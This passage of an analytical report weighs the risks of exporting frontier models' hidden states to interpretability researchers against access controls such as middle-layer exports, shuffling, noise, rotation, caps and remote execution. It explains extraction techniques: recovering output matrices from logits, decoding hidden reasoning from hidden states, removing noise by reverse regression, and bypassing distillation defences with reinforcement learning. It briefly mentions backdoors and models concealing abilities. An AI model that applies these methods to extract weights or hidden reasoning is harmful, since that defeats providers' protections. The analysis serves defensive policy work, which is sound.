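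OpenAI attributed a core part of this activity to people working for Moonshot. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the claim and declined to provide any, citing security. He asked Moonshot for comment but quotes no reply. Anthropic's February post doesn't include a response from any of the three companies either. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model would have included some AI-written text.

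Even if every attribution is correct, the volumes don't show how much the copying helped. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they impose new restrictions. To measure how much distillation helped a particular model, researchers would have to retrain it without the distilled text and compare the two versions. Only the model's developer could do this, and a developer accused of distillation has little reason to publish the result.

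### Hiding the reasoning

Providers have concentrated on protecting full reasoning traces, and customers of OpenAI and Anthropic normally see only a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes Anthropic's measurement of how much full traces help someone copy a model. A student model trained on complete traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries.

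The 8.6-point difference measures how much more full traces helped the student than summaries did. The summaries may also have helped a lot, but measuring their contribution would require the student's score before training.

In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, OpenAI ran a similar comparison on coding and defensive security tasks. Students trained on exact traces again did better than those trained on summaries, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

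Both companies report large improvements in their defences. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the reduction more narrowly, as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. The reduction therefore applies to the hidden reasoning, and copiers may still be collecting many ordinary answers.

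许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts and given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. Much of that traffic was probably input, since models reread long documents and logs during multi-step tasks, so the figure isn't comparable with an estimate of what Claude wrote. The volume still suggests that copiers have been willing to pay a lot for text alone.

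O'Shei reports that in an internal OpenAI test, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also bans thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of coordinated accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese technology report on the same announcement.

Hiding the traces may not prevent copying. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that most tests of such defences stop too early. These tests measure the student immediately after distillation, but a real competitor would then train it with reinforcement learning. When the researchers added this step, data easily available from current interfaces improved the student's reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. A likely explanation is that distillation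 mostly teaches the student how to approach problems, and reinforcement learning then fills in what the summaries left out.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, since its student models also had some reinforcement learning and the exact traces still worked better. But O'Shei describes that stage as lightweight, and longer training might have closed the gap. The two experiments also covered different tasks. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough to reconstruct approximate traces. If they are right, text from an ordinary interface is still a strong source for distillation.

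### What hidden states would add to text

The companies in these accounts wanted examples of a model doing something well, such as fixing code, using tools or working through a hard problem. The exports that interpretability researchers ask for mostly contain no such examples. An SAE is usually trained on the hidden states a model produces when it processes existing text, such as web pages, so the model writes nothing and the recipient gets vectors for text that was already public.

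For a competitor with the aims that Anthropic describes, a few million good answers would probably be more useful than a bulk export of hidden states. Any student model can learn directly from the answers, whatever its width or tokenizer, and the competitor can choose the questions. In the Google DeepMind experiment, hidden states added almost nothing to logits, though nobody has published the same comparison with text written by a frontier model.

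Exporting hidden states from the model's own reasoning carries a different risk. Interpretability researchers have good reason to ask for these states, since they may want to check whether the written reasoning reflects what the model computes. But they would usually need the text as well to interpret the vectors, so the provider would be giving them the reasoning traces it hides from customers.

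Withholding the text would not necessarily solve this. A recipient who has the final hidden states and the output matrix can compute the most likely next token at every position. Since the model usually writes one of its most likely tokens, the recipient could read much of the trace. The vectors that enter the first layer are even easier to decode in most current models, because the same token always has the same vector there. Without any weights, the recipient could treat these vectors as a substitution cipher, in which each symbol always stands for the same word, and solve it from word frequencies or a short passage of known text. It is harder to say how much text a recipient could recover from a middle layer alone, since each vector there mixes information about many tokens.

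So the same number of vectors from the same layer could barely help a competitor, or could undo a protection the provider has spent heavily on, depending on the text the model was processing.

### Stolen weights

As far as is publicly known, no one has computed more of a commercial language model's weights from its outputs than the output matrices of ada and babbage. The distillation campaigns did not involve weights. OpenAI writes that the operators in the July case got the models to reproduce protected reasoning in visible form, without breaking the company's encryption or compromising a database.

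When developers have lost control of weights, people who already had the files passed them on, so no one needed to reconstruct the parameters. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within weeks someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee at one of its customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

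No developer appears to have confirmed that anyone has stolen the full weights of a current leading closed model. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has occurred, because a thief would probably keep it secret and the victim might not notice.

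## Access controls: what each restriction prevents and costs

A provider can limit the risk of an export by removing or altering part of the data before handing it over, or by keeping the data on its own machines and letting approved people work there. Every restriction also prevents some research, and the restrictions that prevent the most research don't always protect the model best. Much of the evidence about these restrictions comes from mathematics, or from tests on logits instead of hidden states.

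### Exporting one middle layer

The most reliable restriction on the data is to export hidden states from only one layer in the middle of the network. Hidden states from that layer can't reveal the weights of later layers or, in most models, the output matrix, because the model computes them before it uses those weights.

The layer that vectors come from matters far more than the number exported. An outsider can learn more about the output matrix from ten thousand final hidden states with their logits than from a billion vectors from layer 40 of an 80-layer model.

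Hidden states from a middle layer still reveal the model's width, and they might help someone train a student model. In the Google DeepMind experiment, such help lowered the smaller student's loss by only 0.005. Restricting export to a layer nearer the top of the network protects the model less. A vector from layer 79 lacks only the last layer's contribution, so anyone with the output matrix could use it to roughly estimate the logits.

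Researchers could still train an SAE for the exported layer. They couldn't train transcoders, which need an MLP's input and output, or follow a concept from layer to layer. A provider could allow some of this work by exporting layers 20, 40 and 60. Even if the recipient could match vectors across those layers, they would still have to solve for the 20 layers in each gap, or about 17 billion weights, at once.

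### Breaking the links between vectors

Withholding the logits for final hidden states makes the output matrix harder to recover. This mainly limits people who study how final hidden states become predictions, and it doesn't affect SAE researchers. But the recipient may be able to get the logits from the public interface, or estimate the matrix from text the model wrote. The restriction works best if the interface returns only text and the export covers text the model didn't write.

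Carlini and colleagues considered a similar rule for interfaces, under which users could adjust logits or see log-probabilities, but not both in the same query. Their attack was about ten times cheaper when they could do both, so the rule would make the attack more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

Shuffling the vectors removes the input-output pairs needed to recover a layer's weights, without harming SAE training. But researchers still need some vectors paired with their text to interpret the features. With a million tokens paired this way, a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would have about 100 examples, and one that occurs once in a million would have about one. A provider could therefore shuffle most of the export and include the text for a small part, or run the finished SAE itself and return the passages where each feature is strongest.

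Shuffling is less reliable if the export includes adjacent layers. Their vectors are similar, so a recipient could probably match a vector from layer 12 with its nearest neighbour in layer 13, even if the provider shuffled the two layers separately. Researchers could easily check this on an open model.

Sampling positions is a weaker version of the same idea. A provider might export vectors from every layer, but for only one token in 20, chosen at random. To reproduce the attention step for the hundredth token of a text, a recipient needs the vectors for all the tokens before it, and would almost never have them. Sampling does not protect the MLPs, because each exported token is still a complete example of what an MLP does. It also prevents research on how information moves between tokens, though SAE training can proceed as before.

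### Fixing the text

A provider can decide which text the model processes. This blocks attacks that choose each input based on earlier answers, including the most efficient methods for recovering attention weights. It also lets the provider exclude the model's own reasoning, which companies now hide from customers to prevent distillation.

Restricting the choice of input text doesn't protect the output matrix. Carlini and colleagues used random prompts in their basic attack, and any sufficiently varied text would also work.

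Limiting export to hidden states from a fixed collection of web pages makes it harder to study particular behaviours. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. The auditor could test whether a classifier can tell from the hidden states if a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If it can't, that is stronger evidence against pandering than sample conversations could provide. But the test requires conversations in which users reveal their politics, and the web pages may contain few of them.

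Researchers could instead submit their text in advance, and the provider could check it and run it once. They would get the data they need but couldn't adapt their inputs to the results.

### Adding noise or rounding the numbers

Carlini and colleagues tested a defence against their own attack by adding random noise to the logits of GPT-2, ada and babbage, then measuring how much less accurately they could recover each output matrix. Repeating a prompt produced the same noise, so an attacker couldn't average it out. They concluded that enough noise would prevent the attack but might make the model less useful. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

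Noise in hidden states is easier to remove if the export also contains exact logits. Take a model with one hidden number g and one logit z = 2g. Suppose that g has a variance of 1 and that the provider adds noise with a variance of 0.25. Fitting z to the noisy number gives a slope of

2 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6

instead of 2. But the recipient can run the regression the other way and predict the noisy number from the exact logit. The noise then averages out, the slope is 0.5, and inverting it gives 2. The same approach works for a full output matrix, given enough tokens. The provider would have to add noise to the logits as well, and even then a recipient who knew the noise levels could correct for them.

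Noise doesn't prevent distillation either. If t is the teacher's vector, Rs the student's vector after conversion to the teacher's width, and e random noise that averages zero, then

average of ‖t + e − Rs‖² = ‖t − Rs‖² + average of ‖e‖²

The last term does not depend on the student, so the best student is the same with or without noise. Noise only makes training less efficient.

SAE research could probably tolerate some noise too, though it would lose the faintest features first. If noise made up 10% of a vector's squared length, spread evenly over 8,192 directions, a feature that accounted for 1% of the squared length would be about 29 times as strong as the noise in its own direction. One that accounted for 0.01% would be only about three times as strong, and researchers might miss it.

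Exporting hidden states at lower precision has similar effects. In one common 8-bit format, the numbers between 8 and 16 are 1 apart, compared with about 0.008 in half precision. This would spoil many attempts to calculate an MLP's output by subtraction, whether the recipient wanted to copy the MLP or study it.

### Applying a secret rotation

A provider could multiply every exported vector by the same secret rotation matrix P. A rotation changes the vectors' entries but preserves their lengths and the angles between them. SAE training depends on distances between vectors, so in principle it works equally well on rotated data. The provider could later use P to convert the finished SAE back to the model's own coordinates.

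The rotation conceals the model's coordinates, but the vectors remain useful for copying. For the output matrix W,

z = Wg = (WP⁻¹)(Pg)

so someone who has the logits and the rotated states can recover WP⁻¹. In the toy model whose output matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), a quarter turn changes the hidden state (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (1, 1) to (−1, 1). The logits are still (1, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 2). Solving for the matrix gives the rows (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (−1, 1), which differ from the originals but produce the correct logits for every rotated state. The recipient could also forge the elliptical signature that researchers have proposed for authenticating log-probabilities, because rotating a sphere doesn't change it.

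Distillation isn't affected. Researchers already train a map R from the student's vectors to the teacher's, and the map can absorb the rotation:

‖Pt − (PR)s‖ = ‖t − Rs‖

The student learns just as much from the rotated vectors.

Rotating the exported hidden states stops recipients from combining them directly with weights from elsewhere. If the provider used a different rotation for each layer, recipients also couldn't get an MLP's output by subtracting one layer's vectors from the next. But with matched vectors from neighbouring layers, they could probably estimate the relative rotation, because the vectors would be similar before rotation.

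Rotating the hidden states mainly prevents researchers from studying individual entries, some of which are unusually large in many models, and from using methods that apply the model's own weights to the vectors. A rotation interferes little with SAE research on a single layer, but it also adds little protection.

### Changing the model

Carlini and colleagues also considered replacing the output matrix with two matrices and a nonlinear function between them. This works only if the intermediate vector has more entries than the vocabulary has tokens. With 128,000 tokens, the second matrix would need at least 16 billion weights, compared with about 1 billion in the original output matrix.

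An easier defense is to disguise the model's width. The researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768 by adding columns to its output matrix and appending random numbers to each final hidden state, with negligible effect on its predictions. This can mislead someone who sees only logits, but someone with the hidden states could probably identify the added numbers because they would be unrelated to the text.

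### Capping the volume

The table compares how many tokens different uses of an export require. The first two rows assume the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B. The others come from experiments, which used smaller models except for NVIDIA's, which used Llama 3.1 70B itself.

| Use of the data | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Recovering the output matrix from final states and logits | 8,200 |
| Having as many equations as unknowns for one MLP | 86,000 |
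| Training an SAE with 16,000 features | 20 million |
| Training an SAE with 128,000 features | 160 million |
| Training NVIDIA's replacement layers, with original weights as a start | 250 million |
| Preparing Google DeepMind's smaller student with hidden states | 2.4 billion |

A cap low enough to protect the output matrix would end SAE training on the final layer. An SAE with 16,000 features trained on 8,000 vectors would have twice as many features as training examples, and could memorise one vector per feature. The sample would also miss about 45% of the features that occur on one token in 10,000, and 92% of those that occur on one token in 100,000.

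A cap might do more to limit distillation. At 160 million tokens, researchers could train a medium-sized SAE but not a million-feature dictionary. A competitor would have about a fifteenth of the hidden states that Google DeepMind used in its smallest first phase of training. The effect on distillation should be tested before anyone relies on it, because Google DeepMind didn't try such small amounts.

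Carlini and colleagues analysed a different cap, on how many logits a user can learn for each prompt. An interface that reveals five logits per query could allow at most 1,638 queries per prompt, which would prevent anyone from detecting a width above about 8,192. They found that the provider must set the limit without regard to the model's true width, because the limit would otherwise reveal it, and must record every user's queries. Because an attacker can open many accounts, the provider must also pool these records across all users, which endangers their privacy.

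A provider of bulk exports deals with a few named institutions, so it can much more easily track how much data each one has received. But if two of them each received 5,000 different pairs of final states and logits, they could combine the pairs and recover the output matrix.

### Training on the provider's machines

The provider can also keep the vectors and let researchers train their SAE on its computers. An SAE with 16,000 features for a model of width 8,192 has about 270 million weights and takes up half a gigabyte, while the 20 million vectors used to train it would take up 328 gigabytes. The finished SAE reveals the model's width and a set of directions that matter at one layer, but it contains no examples of what any layer does to its input.

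This arrangement also makes a limit on total export size useful. At 16 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up as much space as about 260 such SAEs. If the total exported from the provider's machines is less than the information in the weights, nobody can work out all the weights from it alone. This guarantee is loose, because a model compressed to 4 bits per weight takes up only 35 gigabytes, the output matrix takes up 2.1 gigabytes, and a few gigabytes of well-chosen text can be valuable for distillation.

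Training a transcoder on the provider's machines keeps the MLP's exact input-output pairs private, but anyone who receives the transcoder still gets a working copy of the MLP.

Researchers would depend on the provider's hardware, engineers and schedule. Anthropic's researchers estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes 3,844 chip-hours, or 20 days of continuous work on eight chips. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as an appropriate length for most external evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. An evaluator who had to train a transcoder for a larger model in that time would have few days left to use it, unless the provider supplied many more chips.

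### Running experiments remotely

Remote experiments are more flexible. *NNsight and NDIF*, by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, presents a working system for them. A researcher writes ordinary Python code that reads or changes hidden states. The NNsight software turns the code into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, a shared service that has already loaded the model. NDIF runs the researcher's operations between the model's own and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. In one example, a few lines of code set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to 10, and the model completed "The truth is the" with "lie".

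The system supports training loops, so researchers could in principle train an SAE inside it and download only the result. However, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built it for open models, to spare researchers the cost of running them. Users can save any hidden state and change the weights during an experiment. A closed model's provider would have to restrict what users can read and how much they can download.

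An attacker who can edit hidden states can also choose inputs, which a stored export doesn't allow. Separating the attention heads in one layer of Llama 3.1 70B requires 17 billion output numbers, or 34 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a limit of one gigabyte per project would block that method in its published form. But if users could run arbitrary calculations on the host's machines, they could carry out the attack there and export only the results.

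Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" access for arrangements that let auditors run any procedure on a model without being able to copy its parameters. They point out that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent reconstruction. Sharing a few weights probably does little harm, but sharing the products of weights and neuron activations may allow someone to work out the weights, as exporting the neuron sums of a gated MLP would. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for developers to object to particular requests and for someone to adjudicate.

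They also describe a way to avoid most live access. Auditors would write and debug their tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the finished code for the developer to run on the real model. This suits well-defined tests but would slow exploratory research, because researchers often decide what to examine next by looking at the last result.

Charnock and colleagues write that secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer that even its operator can't inspect) and cryptographic proofs are not yet efficient enough for companies to rely on for large computations. Casper and colleagues consider building an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure an open research problem.

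One proposal for the most sensitive work is to have researchers come to the provider's premises. The proposal's analogy is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. On-site work allows almost any experiment and makes the data hard to remove, but it excludes people who can't travel or spend weeks away.

### Vetting, contracts and logs

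Restricting who can receive the data reduces the chance that a recipient will misuse it, but doesn't change what the data reveals. It limits approved researchers' work very little. It excludes everyone else, especially independent researchers and small universities, and makes it harder for other scientists to check the results.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) recommends tiers of access, with the most sensitive reserved for the most trusted researchers, perhaps under confidentiality agreements. A board separate from the company's own research could decide on each project. The paper acknowledges that someone would have to determine who belongs in each tier and what counts as research.

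Casper and colleagues draw on financial auditing, where contracts limit what auditors may disclose, auditors receive training in confidentiality, and the law forbids conflicts of interest. They argue that similar rules could lower the risk from auditors of AI models to about the level companies already accept from employees. Employees may be the greater risk, since developers regularly recruit researchers from each other. The comparison is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it.

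Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but they still leaked. Hidden states would be less valuable to a thief than weights, but they could leak in the same way once several institutions held copies. A provider can close a researcher's account, but it can't withdraw a dataset that someone has already copied.

Audit logs of remote sessions could reveal a user who saves far more data than their project requires, but they can't record what a recipient does with a downloaded file. Carlini and colleagues add that determined attackers can often evade systems that look for suspicious queries.

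A provider could make leaks traceable by adding a slightly different pattern of noise to each recipient's copy. If vectors appeared online, the provider could run the same text through the model again, subtract the true hidden states and compare what remained with its records. If the leaker had rotated the vectors, the provider could estimate the rotation and undo it first. This would make a contract easier to enforce, but it wouldn't prevent copying.

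### What the main proposals recommend

Drawing on a survey of research papers and 12 interviews with AI researchers, Bucknall and Trager recommend that providers build a research interface that offers logits, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and more information about how each model was made. They leave out hidden states and weights because these are sensitive and interpretability methods were still immature.

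That second reason is weaker now than it was in 2023, when one interviewee thought no interpretability technique was mature enough for the largest models. Anthropic's researchers have since trained transcoders on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Bucknall and Trager also state, without citing a source, that someone with comprehensive access to activations could at least approximately infer a model's weights without significant difficulty. The claim is true if "comprehensive" includes the values inside each layer, such as neuron sums, queries and keys. The evidence doesn't support it for residual-stream vectors alone, which are what most SAE research uses.

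Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities. They list some neuron activations under grey-box access, but their middle level, AL2, includes only fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities and the responses of safety filters. Only AL3 includes full access to activations, along with gradients and custom fine-tuning. An export of one middle layer does not clearly fit any of these levels, although it reveals far less than the rest of AL3. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now, but they describe AL3 as experimental. They wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

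*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the most detailed treatment of security. Google supported the project, and 39 experts contributed through workshops and consultations. The report's matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of risk. The table gives the ratings for asking questions of a model and for reading its internals.

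| Risk | Asking questions | Reading internals |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft, including distillation | Medium | High |
| Reconstructing how the developer built the model | Low | Medium |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium |
| Using the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium |

A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that access. But "reading internals" combines activations, weights and details of the architecture, and Hurel and colleagues rate it high for theft because an attacker could remove the weights directly or steal design plans. Anyone who can read the weights can steal them, so the rating is weak evidence about the risk from hidden states alone. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect others to revise them.

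The recommended controls would prevent most bulk exports. Those against theft include environments from which no data can leave, logging, staff screening, and contracts that require recipients to destroy data afterwards. The recommendations also include a contractual ban on recording data in ways that resemble distillation. Collecting hidden states to train SAEs could easily fall under such a ban, so a contract would need an explicit exception for it.

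Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, likewise concentrate on protecting remote evaluations instead of exporting data.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to an official rule. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, but providers who don't follow it must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The *Overview* gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcement.

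According to Hurel and colleagues, providers who sign the Code agree to give independent evaluators sufficient access, time and information, including access to a model's internal components where appropriate. The Code doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues believe that black-box access is the minimum it requires, and that a provider may offer further access, including to activations, to reduce the risk that a model conceals its abilities. These terms apply to evaluators working on a particular model, and neither group mentions a duty to release hidden states for general research.

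### Caution and lost scrutiny

The main reason for caution is that a release is permanent. Known methods can't reconstruct a transformer's layers from residual-stream vectors, but someone might find one that can, and recipients would still have the data. The risk also depends on things the provider can't control, such as what other data a recipient has. Bucknall and Trager warn that once dangerous capabilities have spread, preventing their misuse may be particularly hard. However, an old model loses commercial value as better ones appear, so the provider has less to lose over time.

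A cautious provider can offer remote access instead of bulk export, which can support most of the same research and lets the provider change the rules later. This is a strong argument against exporting every layer, because the value of such exports for training a copy is largely untested.

Withholding hidden states, however, means outsiders can judge a model only by samples of its behaviour. Casper and colleagues argue that such black-box tests can reveal failures but provide little evidence that there are none. They add that these tests have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms.

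Secrecy also affects which questions researchers ask. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to study how models keep track of names such as x and y that stand for other words. The closed models did this easily, but the open ones at the time struggled, so the researcher wondered whether the open models' inner workings were worth studying. Other researchers told Bucknall and Trager they had dropped projects for lack of access. Stronger open models have since reduced this problem, except for abilities or failures that appear only in the best closed models.

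Companies know about this dispute but also have a stake in it. Casper and colleagues note that when Google lobbied the EU over the AI Act in 2021, it claimed, without giving evidence, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code.

Most of these arguments for access concern live work on a model, including gradients, fine-tuning and edits to its hidden states. Researchers could use a stored export to train SAEs or to test whether a model represents a user's politics, but they couldn't check whether changing a feature changes the model's behaviour. An export of one middle layer offers part of the scientific benefit of white-box access and carries a much smaller part of its risk. The summary of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations. On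 the present evidence, the security concerns about this kind of export are too weak to justify a general refusal.

### Matching controls to exports

The table applies to a model whose interface returns only text, and whose embedding table and output matrix are separate.

| Export | Weight reconstruction | Distillation | Design details | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Shuffled vectors from one middle layer | No input-output pairs to solve from | Little help in tests | Width | Public text, with labels for a small sample |
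| (b) Final hidden states with logits | Output matrix, from about 8,200 tokens | Full logits, a clear gain over ordinary text | Width and normalisation | Withhold the logits or keep the data in-house. Caps and rotation don't help |
| (c) Input and output of one MLP | Enough equations, but no known way to solve them | Working copy of one component | Width | Withhold neuron values, limit the number of layers, use contracts |
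| (d) Every layer, at every position | Separate problem for each layer, still unsolved | Best data for copying layers, largely untested | Width and depth | Remote or on-site work |
| Neuron sums, or queries, keys and values with layer inputs | Simple regression recovers the weights involved | Exact copies of those components | Sizes of the components | Don't export |
| Hidden states from the model's private reasoning | Depends on the layers | May reveal the reasoning text | Depends on the layers | Remote or on-site work |
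| A finished SAE, without the vectors | Far too little information for the full weights | Little help expected | Width | Limit on total file size |
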